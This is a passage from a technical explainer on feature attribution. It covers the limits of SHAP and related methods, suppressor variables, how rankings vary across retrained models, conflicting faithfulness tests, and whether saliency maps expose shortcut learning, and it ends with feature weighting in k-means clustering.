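One awkward pair of models is enough to prove the bound, so the bound does not show that SHAP misleads people about most networks. It also concerns a model's behaviour near one input. Complete scores do sum to exactly the difference between the model's output and the baseline average.

Linear models are exempt because their slope is the same everywhere, so changing it far from the input also changes it nearby. Dividing a feature's Shapley value, $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, by its distance from the average recovers the slope $w_j$. This fails only if the feature is at its average, as in the example of $f(x) = x$ at 0. Even in a linear model, the score and the slope can have opposite signs. An applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for income from a model in which more income always helps.

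The theorem is about the worst case, so it matters whether networks trained in practice fail the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset and used feature scores to answer two kinds of question about 20 test examples: which way to change a feature to increase the output (the recourse task), and whether the output depended on a feature (the spurious-feature task). Gradients and LIME did better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients in some tests, but no method beat guessing in others. Twenty examples are too few to rank methods that perform similarly, but the failures are evidence that the problem also occurs outside functions built for a proof. They also show that giving up completeness does not guarantee success.

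In the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the task and then evaluating the model repeatedly on the inputs that matter for it. To check whether up to $5,000 more income would help an applicant, one can raise the income in steps of $500 and look at the ten outputs. In the plateau example, the output would stay the same for inputs between −0.4 and 0.4 and drop farther out. KernelSHAP also runs the model on many altered inputs, so the direct check need not take more computation.

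Running the model on changed inputs takes a lot of computation when the question covers many combinations of changes. Trying every combination of five values for each of ten features takes $5^{10}$ runs, or nearly ten million. Random sampling takes fewer runs but can miss rare behaviour. If 1% of the permitted changes would raise the model's output, 300 random tries find at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. If only 0.01% would, 300 tries find one about 3% of the time. The user also needs access to the model, which an applicant with only a printed list of feature scores doesn't have.

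### A useful feature that carries no information

Running the model can settle how it behaves, but a model can depend on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome, like age in the blood pressure example. Suppose a courier wants to know the weight $y$ of the goods in a sealed crate. One feature, $x_1 = y + d$, is the total weight on the scale, and the other, $x_2 = d$, is the weight of the empty crate. If crates are assigned to goods at random, the weight of the crate carries no information about the weight of the goods. Yet the best predictor is

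$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

which gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, as large in size as the weight on $x_1$. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use the same equations to introduce suppressor variables, which are features that improve predictions by removing noise from other features, without being related to the target themselves.

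Attributions can mislead in the same way as coefficients. Suppose a model predicts the weight of goods by subtracting the crate's weight, $x_2$, from the total weight, $x_1$. Goods weigh 3 kg on average and crates 2 kg. For 3 kg of goods in a 4 kg crate, the total and the crate are each 2 kg above average, so the marginal version of SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of +2 and $x_2$ a score of −2. The prediction is average, but the crate appears to have had a large effect on it.

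The conditional version reduces the scores but doesn't make them zero. If both weights are normally distributed with the same variance and we know only the total of 7 kg, we would attribute half of the extra 2 kg to the goods and expect them to weigh 4 kg. If we knew only the crate's weight, we would still expect 3 kg, and if we knew both, we would get exactly 3 kg. The total adds 1 kg if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, while the crate adds nothing if it comes first and −1 kg if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 1/2 for the total and −1/2 for the crate.

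*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains this in causal terms. The total weight is a "collider", meaning a common effect, of the goods and the crate. The weights of goods and crate are unrelated across all shipments, but among shipments that total 7 kg, a heavier crate always means lighter goods. This induced relationship is called collider bias, and *cc-Shapley* treats it and suppression as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

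### Is the score at fault?

Haufe and colleagues think attribution methods should not give credit to suppressors if attributions are to serve their usual purposes. They list permutation importance, gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, LRP and both versions of SHAP among the methods that do. They propose requiring the statistical association property, which means that a feature should get a significant non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. In the courier's warehouse, a scientist using a method without this property might report the crate's weight as a predictor of its contents, or a manager might try to change the contents by changing the crate. A heavier crate would not even change the prediction, because the total on the scale would rise by the same amount.

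The same problem affects searches for models that rely on shortcuts. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a model might use a watermark in an image only to remove noise from other features. The watermark could then get a high score even though it carries no information about the answer and the model is not using it as a shortcut.

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe only the model. By that standard, it is right to score $x_2$ as important, because the formula uses it. If the device that weighs empty crates gets stuck at zero, the prediction for this shipment will be 4 kg too high, so whoever maintains the system needs to know that the feature matters. The feature also improves accuracy. With equal variances, a predictor that has only the total leaves half of the variance in $y$ unexplained, and adding the crate's weight explains the rest. Covert, Lundberg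 and Lee define a feature's importance by how much predictive power it provides to the model, and by that definition the crate's weight is important. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) concludes that whether a change in importance caused by correlation is a distortion depends on what the measure is for.

Both sides agree about the arithmetic. The score correctly describes the formula, and the error lies in reading it as a claim about goods and crates. Haufe and colleagues argue convincingly that careful reading of the model won't prevent this error. Suppose another model subtracts rent from income to predict how much a household can save, and the two features are independent. It has the same formula, $x_1 - x_2$, but both features are informative about the target. No method that examines only the formula can tell the two cases apart. Doing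 so requires data on how the features relate to each other and to the target, and causal claims require more than that.

One remedy, the Pattern method, replaces each weight in a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. For the courier:

$$\text{Cov}(x_1, f) = \text{Var}(y), \qquad \text{Cov}(x_2, f) = 0$$

The crate now gets a score of zero. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to non-linear models with PatternLocal, which fits a local linear model, as LIME does, and then measures how each feature varies with that model's output among similar training cases. They tested it on an artificial problem with three features, in which the label depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Two features each contain one signal with the same noise added or subtracted, and the third contains only that noise. LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients assigned substantial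 importance to the noise feature, while PatternLocal assigned it almost none.

Covariance has the opposite weakness. Suppose the courier also records the postage, which depends on the weight of the goods, but the model doesn't use the postage as an input. Postage still varies with the output, so Pattern gives it credit. Pattern would therefore be a bad way to find out which columns the model needs.

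The association property also does not always identify the right features. In the problem with two signals, the label depends on whether the signals' signs match, so each feature that contains a signal is independent of the label on its own. If we apply the property literally to single features, neither should get any credit, although together they help determine the label. Testing one feature at a time therefore cannot distinguish a suppressor from one of two interacting features.

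### When equally good models rank features differently

When features are correlated, retraining a model can also change their attribution scores. Suppose two features are almost identical measurements of a tumour's size. One model might use only the first, another only the second, and a third might average them, and all three could be equally accurate. A faithful attribution would rank the features differently for each model. Researchers call the set of models with nearly the best achievable accuracy the Rashomon set. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that a feature's importance can vary widely within this set.

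Gradient boosting makes the differences larger. It builds a series of small decision trees, each trained on the errors left by the previous trees. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated features, it captures much of the signal they share. Later trees are then less likely to use the other feature, because it has less left to explain. A different random seed can reverse which feature has the advantage.

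Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, turn this into an impossibility theorem. They consider three properties of a ranking of features:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom above.)

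Suppose one model gives income a higher score than debt, and another gives debt a higher score than income. A complete ranking must put one feature first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one model. This is the whole proof of the preprint's central theorem, which assumes only that models with opposite rankings exist. The theorem is one of 305 reported as checked in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but it cannot confirm that anyone's trained models satisfy it.

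The assumption is easy to justify when two features are exactly interchangeable in the data, because swapping them inside any model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged. Caraker and colleagues also claim that standard training cannot escape the problem when features are correlated, but concede that one step in their argument is informal. Their experiments point to a narrower conclusion. They trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and measured how often two models ranked a pair of features in opposite orders, a rate that can be at most about 50%.

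| Pair of features | Correlation | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

Correlation between features evidently makes their ranking unstable only if the features are also similarly important. In data from the online lender Lending Club, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much to the predictions, and the researchers found no unstable pairs.

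The preprint's numerical predictions depend on further assumptions that fit real models less well. One is that a feature's score is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. The researchers found that the ratio between the two typically varied by about 35% across trees with a single split, and by 66% across trees six levels deep. Another assumption implies that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the favoured one will get $1/(1 - 0.9^2)$, or about 5.3, times as many splits as the other. The measured ratio was 2.0 for single-split trees and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. Caraker and colleagues advise treating these formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

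Their survey of 77 public datasets is better evidence that the problem is common. They trained 20 models on each dataset, and in 52 of them (68%) at least one correlated pair of features changed order more than 10% of the time. The preprint's introduction presents this as the share of datasets in which the "most important feature" changes, which is more than the survey measured. Some of the instability in the breast cancer experiment also came from the researchers' use of a different division into training and test cases for each model. When they held the data fixed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435. (The preprint is careless about earlier work too. It credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP has both properties.)

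Random error in the scores themselves causes a smaller part of the disagreement. In one check with neural networks, Caraker and colleagues recomputed one network's approximate SHAP values 20 times with different background samples. They found that 11% of pairs were unstable, compared with 87% across 20 retrained networks.

The preprint recommends averaging the size of each feature's scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the averages are too close to separate. In simulated data, averaging reduced reversals to below 1%. In the breast cancer data, the order of perimeter and area still reversed between averages over 25 models about 30% of the time. The reported rate fell to zero with averages over 50 models, but the experiment had only 50 models, so there was no second, independent average to compare with the first.

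Averaging also changes what the scores explain. An average over retrained models describes what a training procedure tends to produce, which suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements generally help to predict cancer. But a lender uses one model to decide on a loan application. In a simulation with 25 models and several correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues found that the main reason for refusal depended on the model used for 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants. Averaging gives each applicant a stable reason, but it may not be why the lender's model refused them.

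## Do feature scores expose a classifier that relies on the wrong thing?

People often compute feature scores to detect a model that relies on a spurious feature, such as the branch in the loan example or a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Scores can expose such a model only if they are faithful. Researchers test faithfulness by checking the scores against the model's responses to altered inputs, or by building models in which they already know which feature matters.

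### Testing scores without a known answer

Suppose a lender's model uses three yes-or-no features:

$$f = 0.6 \times \max(\text{job}, \text{security}) + 0.4 \times \text{history}$$

An applicant with a job, security and a good credit history scores 1. We remove a feature by setting it to 0. The Shapley values are 0.3 for the job, 0.3 for security and 0.4 for credit history.

A deletion test removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each removal. If the highest-scoring features matter most, the output falls quickly, so a low average is good. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a high average is good. The average is the area under the curve of output against number of features. If we remove history first, the output drops to 0.6. Removing the job leaves it at 0.6, because security alone is enough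 to keep it there, and removing security takes it to 0. The average is 0.4.

| Order of importance | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| history, job, security | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| job, history, security | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| job, security, history | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The first order scores better on deletion and the second on insertion. Removing only the job doesn't change the score, but adding only the job to an empty application raises it by more than adding only the credit history does. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that deletion tests, like occlusion, make whichever input is removed first look useless when either of two inputs is enough.

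Two related tests, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text classifiers in 2020, look only at the set $R$ of top-ranked features:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(\text{only } R)$$

Higher comprehensiveness is better but, despite the name, so is lower sufficiency. If $R$ is the credit history, comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.6. If $R$ is the job, comprehensiveness is 0 and sufficiency is 0.4, so the credit history does better on comprehensiveness and the job does better on sufficiency.

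The difference matters when looking for shortcuts. Suppose a model diagnoses cancer whenever an image contains either a tumour or a particular hospital's watermark. In an image with both, deleting the watermark doesn't change the diagnosis, so an explanation that points to the watermark earns no credit for comprehensiveness. The model's reliance on the watermark shows up only when we keep the watermark and remove everything else.

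Infidelity tests the scores themselves and not just their order. We remove a random set of features $I$, add up their scores, and compare the sum with the actual drop in output:

$$\text{infidelity} = E_I\Big[\Big(\sum_{j \in I}\phi_j - [f(x) - f(x \text{ without } I)]\Big)^2\Big]$$

If we remove one feature at a time, the drops are 0 for the job, 0 for security and 0.4 for history. These are the same as the occlusion scores, so occlusion has an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values have 0.06. If we remove two at a time, occlusion has 0.12 and the Shapley values still have 0.06, so the better method depends on how many features we remove. Sarpong and Commey also mention completeness, a test that Shapley values pass automatically, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that passing it guarantees little.

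All these tests run the model on inputs unlike those it trained on. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, note that accuracy may then drop because the input is strange, not because an important feature is missing. One remedy is to retrain without the top-ranked features, but this tests a second model instead of the original. If nearly everyone with a job also has security for the loan, a lender can drop the job column, retrain and lose almost no accuracy. Zhou and colleagues point out that the test would then reject a correct claim that the original model used the job column.

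Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues described a much simpler check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers and recomputed the saliency maps. According to Yang and Kim's summary, some methods produced maps that looked identical, although the features were now irrelevant to the prediction. Such maps cannot show what the network learned. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass shows only that the parameters make some difference to the map.

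### Criteria that pick different winners

Conflicts between these tests do not depend on an odd choice of model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the output. With all four features present the output is 20. They compare three explanations, using the two top-ranked features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

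| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The top row's scores equal the drop in output when each feature alone is removed, so they have zero infidelity. But keeping only the two highest-scoring features gives an output of just 1.

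Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. A list of important features might mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and we cannot check the list until we know which. They think the purpose of the explanation should settle this. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. The notice is meant to discourage discrimination and to help the applicant improve a later application, and these purposes affect what an accurate notice has to disclose.

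*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, writing ten faithfulness criteria in a common form and proving that one explanation is optimal for all of them. The proof assumes that there is a set of scores whose sums always correlate as well as possible with the effects of removing features. No such scores exist for the lender's model. Removing history has more effect than removing security, so history needs the higher score. But removing the job and security together lowers the output by 0.6, while removing the job and history lowers it by only 0.4, so security needs the higher score. The theorem holds only where features interact too little to produce such conflicts.

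Some researchers choose a measure because it did well in earlier tests. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing attention layers affects explanations of language models, uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency because Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that they were better than four other measures at picking out faithful explanations. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, that comparison counted how often each measure scored a faithful explanation above a random one. A measure can do well on this test without helping to choose between two reasonable explanations.

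The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods under deletion and insertion depends heavily on this choice. In a small comparison of three methods on one image classifier, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*) found that their own method stayed ahead of the other two, even though its score fell from 0.466 with black pixels to 0.261 with blurred ones. The two findings are compatible because a method with a large lead can stay ahead even when the scores change a lot.

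Møller and colleagues trained a neural network, Ra-NEM, specifically to produce maps with good insertion and deletion curves. They tested it on 1,000 photographs and four classifiers, and subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for plain gradients. On one of the four classifiers it came fifth, 0.139 behind the best method. They suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts a map without trying any deletions on the image, so it sometimes focuses on the wrong part of the image.

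A high score here shows that restoring pixels in the map's order quickly restores the classifier's output. It is not independent evidence that the map is faithful in any other sense, because Ra-NEM was trained on the same test, with the same black and blurred replacements. Møller and colleagues also randomised the classifier's parameters and found almost no correlation (0.051) between the old and new maps. They take this to mean that Ra-NEM has not simply learned to outline the main object. But even a network that only outlined the main object would produce different maps after randomisation, because Ra-NEM works from the classifier's internal representations, which randomising the parameters scrambles.

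### Models with a planted feature

A more direct test is to build a model whose reliance on a feature is known. Yang and Kim pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into 100,000 pictures of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The scene network was 94.0% accurate with the objects and 95.5% accurate without them, and for most images its confidence rose when the object was removed. If an attribution map for this network scores a dog higher than the piece of bedroom behind it, the map is wrong. Some methods made this mistake more often than others, and their ranking depended on which of three comparisons Yang and Kim used.

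Zhou and colleagues wanted to guarantee that the model used the planted feature. They noticed that earlier experimenters had sometimes planted a feature that predicted the label perfectly but had left the original clues in place, so the model could have ignored the plant. They therefore destroyed the original clues:

1. Take photographs of two similar species of bird, and keep each label with probability $r = 1/2$ or else flip it. The bird now carries no information about the label.
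2. Add an artifact, such as a watermark, a blur or a change of brightness, to part of every image whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network on the result and test it on new images altered in the same way.

A model that ignores the artifact has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% here. The chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right by guessing is less than one in $10^{40}$. A network that accurate must be using the artifact, so almost all the attribution should fall on the altered part of the image.

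Of the 100 trained networks, 70 passed 95%. SHAP did best of the five saliency methods, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on the altered region. That region covered 40% of the image on average, so random noise would have scored 40%. Pixels in the region got roughly three times as much credit each as pixels outside it, which a careful viewer might notice, but nearly a third of the credit went to parts of the image that had nothing to do with the label. SHAP's success also depended heavily on the type of artifact. None of the methods was reliable for the less visible artifacts, which people most need help finding.

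The maps often showed a watermark's presence better than its absence. In these networks, a missing watermark is as good a reason for a negative prediction as a watermark is for a positive one. But a method that hides parts of an image can remove a watermark much more easily than it can add one. Someone looking at the maps for negative predictions might conclude that the network had recognised something about the bird.

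Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A recurrent network with an attention layer got over 97% of the labels right, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. Over 11 training runs, those articles received an average of 12.0% of the attention, and the useless articles in the first half received about as much.

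They also tested rationale models, in which one part selects some words and another part predicts from those words alone. These models did much better. In the simpler experiment, the models selected almost exactly the articles in all but one setting. In the harder one, they missed some of the useful articles and selected some useless ones. A rationale model's prediction can depend only on the selected words, but it may not depend on all of them.

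Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, analysed saliency methods on artificial data in which logical rules determine the label. None of the methods captured all the necessary information in every scenario. The failures are therefore not limited to photographs of birds, although tests on artificial data cannot show how often they occur in practice.

### Watermarks that the model never learned to use

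In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The relevance maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than the other. Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The watermark became a standard example of a flaw that attribution can uncover.

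*Feature salience* (2026), by Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe, asks whether the maps would have looked any different if the model had not learned the shortcut. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three datasets. In the confounded one, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced one, half of each had it, and in the third there were no watermarks. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on all three. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph:

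| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had learned the shortcut, since they did much worse when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, but the maps hardly reflected this. Clark and colleagues measured how much importance fell on the watermark's position, relative to the average for the image, under five attribution settings, including the two forms of LRP with the parameters that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. All three kinds of network produced maps with a clearly visible watermark, and the maps resembled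 the output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any network.

For the confounded networks, a missing watermark is about as strong evidence of a cat as a watermark is of a dog, so a good map should also highlight the place where the watermark would be. On images without a watermark, the maps tended to give that place only about average importance.

This is strong evidence against reading a highlighted watermark as a learned shortcut, but weaker evidence that the maps were unfaithful. Networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse when one appeared (bottom row), so the watermark did affect their output and it may be right for a map to highlight it. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the scores, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a signed map would separate parts of the image that suggest a dog from parts that get in the way. In either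 case, the original discovery needed a further check, such as adding the watermark to other photographs and counting how many predictions changed.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations would help an engineer discover that a model relies on the wrong thing. In its hypothetical example, she receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the radiographs. The paper also cites a real hip fracture model that relied on the type of scanner.

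To find out, they planted spurious features (a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in hand and knee radiographs and in photographs of dogs. For example, in hand radiographs labelled by stage of bone development, they pasted a tag reading "MGH" onto every image from the pre-puberty class. They tested each model by adding the feature to images that lacked it and that the model had put in another class. The spurious score is the fraction of these images that the model then moves to the class that had the feature in training. If adding the tag makes the model reclassify 90 out of 100 older hands as pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores for all three features and all classes were below 0.1.

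They then compared maps from spurious and normal models under three conditions:

| Comparison | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged image, against a map that marks only the tag | Can someone confirm a known shortcut? | Often yes for tags and stripes, less so for blur |
| Both models' maps of an untagged image | Would someone who never sees the tag notice a problem? | No method gave conclusive evidence |
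| Both models' maps of a tagged image | Might someone accuse a normal model? | Attribution methods were prone to false alarms |

The middle condition is strict, because a real engineer would probably have test images from the same hospital, some of them with tags, and might notice if the map highlighted a tag. But the last condition shows that the map can also highlight a tag when the model does not rely on it, so the engineer could not conclude from this that the model relies on the tag.

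*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective for unknown spurious features after all, if they are scored by comparing explanations of spurious models with explanations of normal ones. This comparison can show that the maps contain information about the shortcut, but an engineer without a normal model to compare against would still have to recognise that information unaided.

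Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, or the results of a concept method, which measures how much a prediction depends on something the user has named, such as stripes. A control group saw only the predictions. When participants had no warning about possible spurious features, none of the explanations helped them detect the faulty models. When they did have a warning, only the concept method helped, and only for visible features. SmoothGrad maps did not help even with a warning, although attributions had seemed able to reveal a known tag in the numerical comparisons.

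### Do heat maps help people catch mistakes?

A heat map that fails to expose a shortcut might still help people notice individual errors. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay users an image, a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some users also saw a heat map that explained the label. Others saw a heat map from a separate program that finds the most conspicuous object in an image without using the classifier. A third group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

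| Users saw | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| and a Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| and a map from Extremal Perturbation, a masking method | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| and a map of the most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| and three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These figures include images that the researchers altered to fool the classifier. On everyday images, the differences among the three kinds of heat map were not statistically significant. On dog breeds, users did significantly worse with the Extremal Perturbation maps or the similar images than with no explanation. The classifier mislabeled two-thirds of the images in the pool, so someone who always answered "wrong" could expect to score about 67%, which is higher than any group scored on dogs.

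The maps looked more useful on unaltered everyday images, weighted to match how often easy and hard ones occur. The classifier alone, with a fixed confidence threshold for accepting its labels, was 80.8% accurate. Users who saw its confidence reached 84.8%, and heat maps raised this to as much as 88.8%. But maps of the most conspicuous object also helped, although they contain no information about how the classifier works. The benefit may come from directing attention to the object so people can judge the label for themselves, which is useful but would not reveal a shortcut outside the object. On unaltered dog photographs, users with heat maps did worse than the classifier alone.

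Nguyen and colleagues also found that three common automatic scores for heat maps correlated poorly with users' accuracy. All three measure how well a map overlaps with a box a person drew around the object. A map can therefore highlight the expected place without helping anyone find errors. This result does not directly apply to deletion curves.

### Turning a suspicion into a test

An attribution map can support an existing suspicion that a model uses a visible feature, but a clean map does not rule out a shortcut. The images may not contain the feature, or the model may be using its absence. The cue may also be spread over the whole picture, like blur or the characteristics of a scanner, so that it doesn't stand out on the map. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on images that contain the suspected feature, for the class it is supposed to predict. Even then, someone should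 add or remove the feature to see whether the prediction changes, because maps from normal models also highlight tags and watermarks.

Defenders of attribution can reply that a feature can be tested directly only after someone has thought of it, and that maps can suggest what to test. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives an encouraging example. In its classifier's training set, every picture of an automobile had a small white square in one corner. On test images with the square, the highest point of the map was on the square 96% of the time for a gradient map and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the highest point was still in that corner 56% and 92% of the time. Grad-CAM therefore often pointed to a shortcut that was not in the picture, which is more than Adebayo and colleagues' results would suggest. However, this is one demonstration with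 a bright mark in a fixed position, and the textbook warns that the maps help "only if you know to check".

Defenders also object to judging the method by one map at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that an auditor can look for patterns across thousands of maps, and cites researchers who found Clever Hans predictors by clustering maps without knowing what to look for. The paper's own method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that combined maps can reveal shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. These methods make an auditor less likely to overlook a rare pattern. Clustering alone would not solve the watermark problem, since maps that all highlight the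 same edges would also form a cluster. Comparing models trained on different data is more promising, because an auditor can keep the images the same while varying what the models learned.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) presents a method for finding shortcuts that the auditor doesn't know in advance and that may vary from image to image. The researchers use maps to pick out regions that seem to contribute to a shortcut or to the real task, then intervene on those regions inside the trained model to see whether its performance changes. A change in performance provides evidence beyond the maps themselves.

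Shanklin and colleagues note that the ambiguity of explanations can let a provider choose one that is hard to contest, which makes independent checks even more important. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any audit, auditors train a model that must use a known artifact of the kind they fear, such as blur, and run the planned attribution method on it. If the method misses the planted blur, its failure to find blur in the real model is very little evidence that the model doesn't use it.

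## How are features scored and weighted when data are sorted into clusters?

With a classifier, we can compare the features the model uses with labels that came from outside it. A clustering algorithm creates its labels from the features themselves, so using those same features to explain the clusters can easily become circular.

### k-means and the scale of a feature

The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between the cases and the centres of their clusters:

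$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{k}\ \sum_{i \text{ in cluster } c}\ \sum_j (x_{ij} - \mu_{cj})^2$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of case $i$, and $\mu_{cj}$ is the average of feature $j$ in cluster $c$. The usual procedure starts with $k$ randomly chosen cases as centres. It assigns every case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats both steps until no case changes cluster. It can stop at a grouping that isn't the best overall, so the result depends on the starting cases.

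The units of measurement act as weights, even though the formula contains none. Suppose one of the shop's customers visits twice a month and spends $100, a second visits twice and spends $160, and a third visits ten times and spends $100. If spending is measured in dollars, the squared distance between the first and second customers is 3,600, and between the first and third it is 64. If spending is measured in hundreds of dollars, the first of these distances drops to 0.36 and the second stays at 64, so the first customer's nearest neighbour is now the second customer instead of the third. Multiplying a feature by $s$ is the same as giving its squared differences a weight of $s^2$.

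Analysts therefore usually rescale the features first, dividing each one by its standard deviation (z-scoring) or by its range. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim, in *Shapley-Inspired Feature Weighting in k-means with No Additional Hyperparameters*, prefer the range because z-scoring gives less weight to features with two peaks, which are often the ones that separate groups. For example, if half the customers have a value of 0 and half have 1, the standard deviation is 1/2 and z-scoring puts the halves 2 units apart. A bell-shaped feature with the same range might have a standard deviation of 1/6, and z-scoring would stretch its range to 6 units. But range scaling depends entirely on the two most extreme values, so one very rich customer can squeeze everyone else's income into a narrow band.

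### Learning the weights during clustering

Some algorithms adjust the weights as they form the clusters. The weighted k-means objective is $\sum_j w_jD_j$, where $D_j$ is the dispersion of feature $j$, the part of the unweighted objective that comes from that feature. If the weights only have to add up to 1, the sum is smallest when all the weight is on the feature with the smallest dispersion, so these algorithms need some way to spread the weight across features.

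Tsai and Chiu's FWSA (2008) calculates the ratio of separation between clusters to spread within them for each feature. It then moves each feature's weight halfway towards that feature's share of the sum of these ratios. With two features, equal starting weights and ratios of 3 and 1, the weights become 0.625 and 0.375. Chakraborty and Das's LW-k-means (2022) is sparse, meaning it can set weights to exactly zero. With one choice of its other settings, each weight is half of $1/D_j - \lambda$, where $D_j$ is the feature's dispersion, or zero if that difference is negative. If the dispersions are 1 and 4 and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the weights are 0.35 and 0. The analyst has to choose $\lambda$, and the recommended search can take 100,000 runs.

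In 2025, Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim introduced Shapley Reweighted k-means, or SHARK, which needs no settings beyond those of k-means. It treats the features as players in a cooperative game. For a given grouping, the value of a set of features $S$ is the part of the cost that comes from them:

$$v(S) = \sum_{j \in S} D_j$$

Adding feature $j$ always raises this by $D_j$, whichever features are already present. Its Shapley value is therefore just $D_j$, which k-means computes anyway. A high value is a bad sign here because it means the feature varies a lot within clusters. SHARK makes each weight proportional to the reciprocal:

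$$w_j = \frac{1/D_j}{\sum_l 1/D_l}$$

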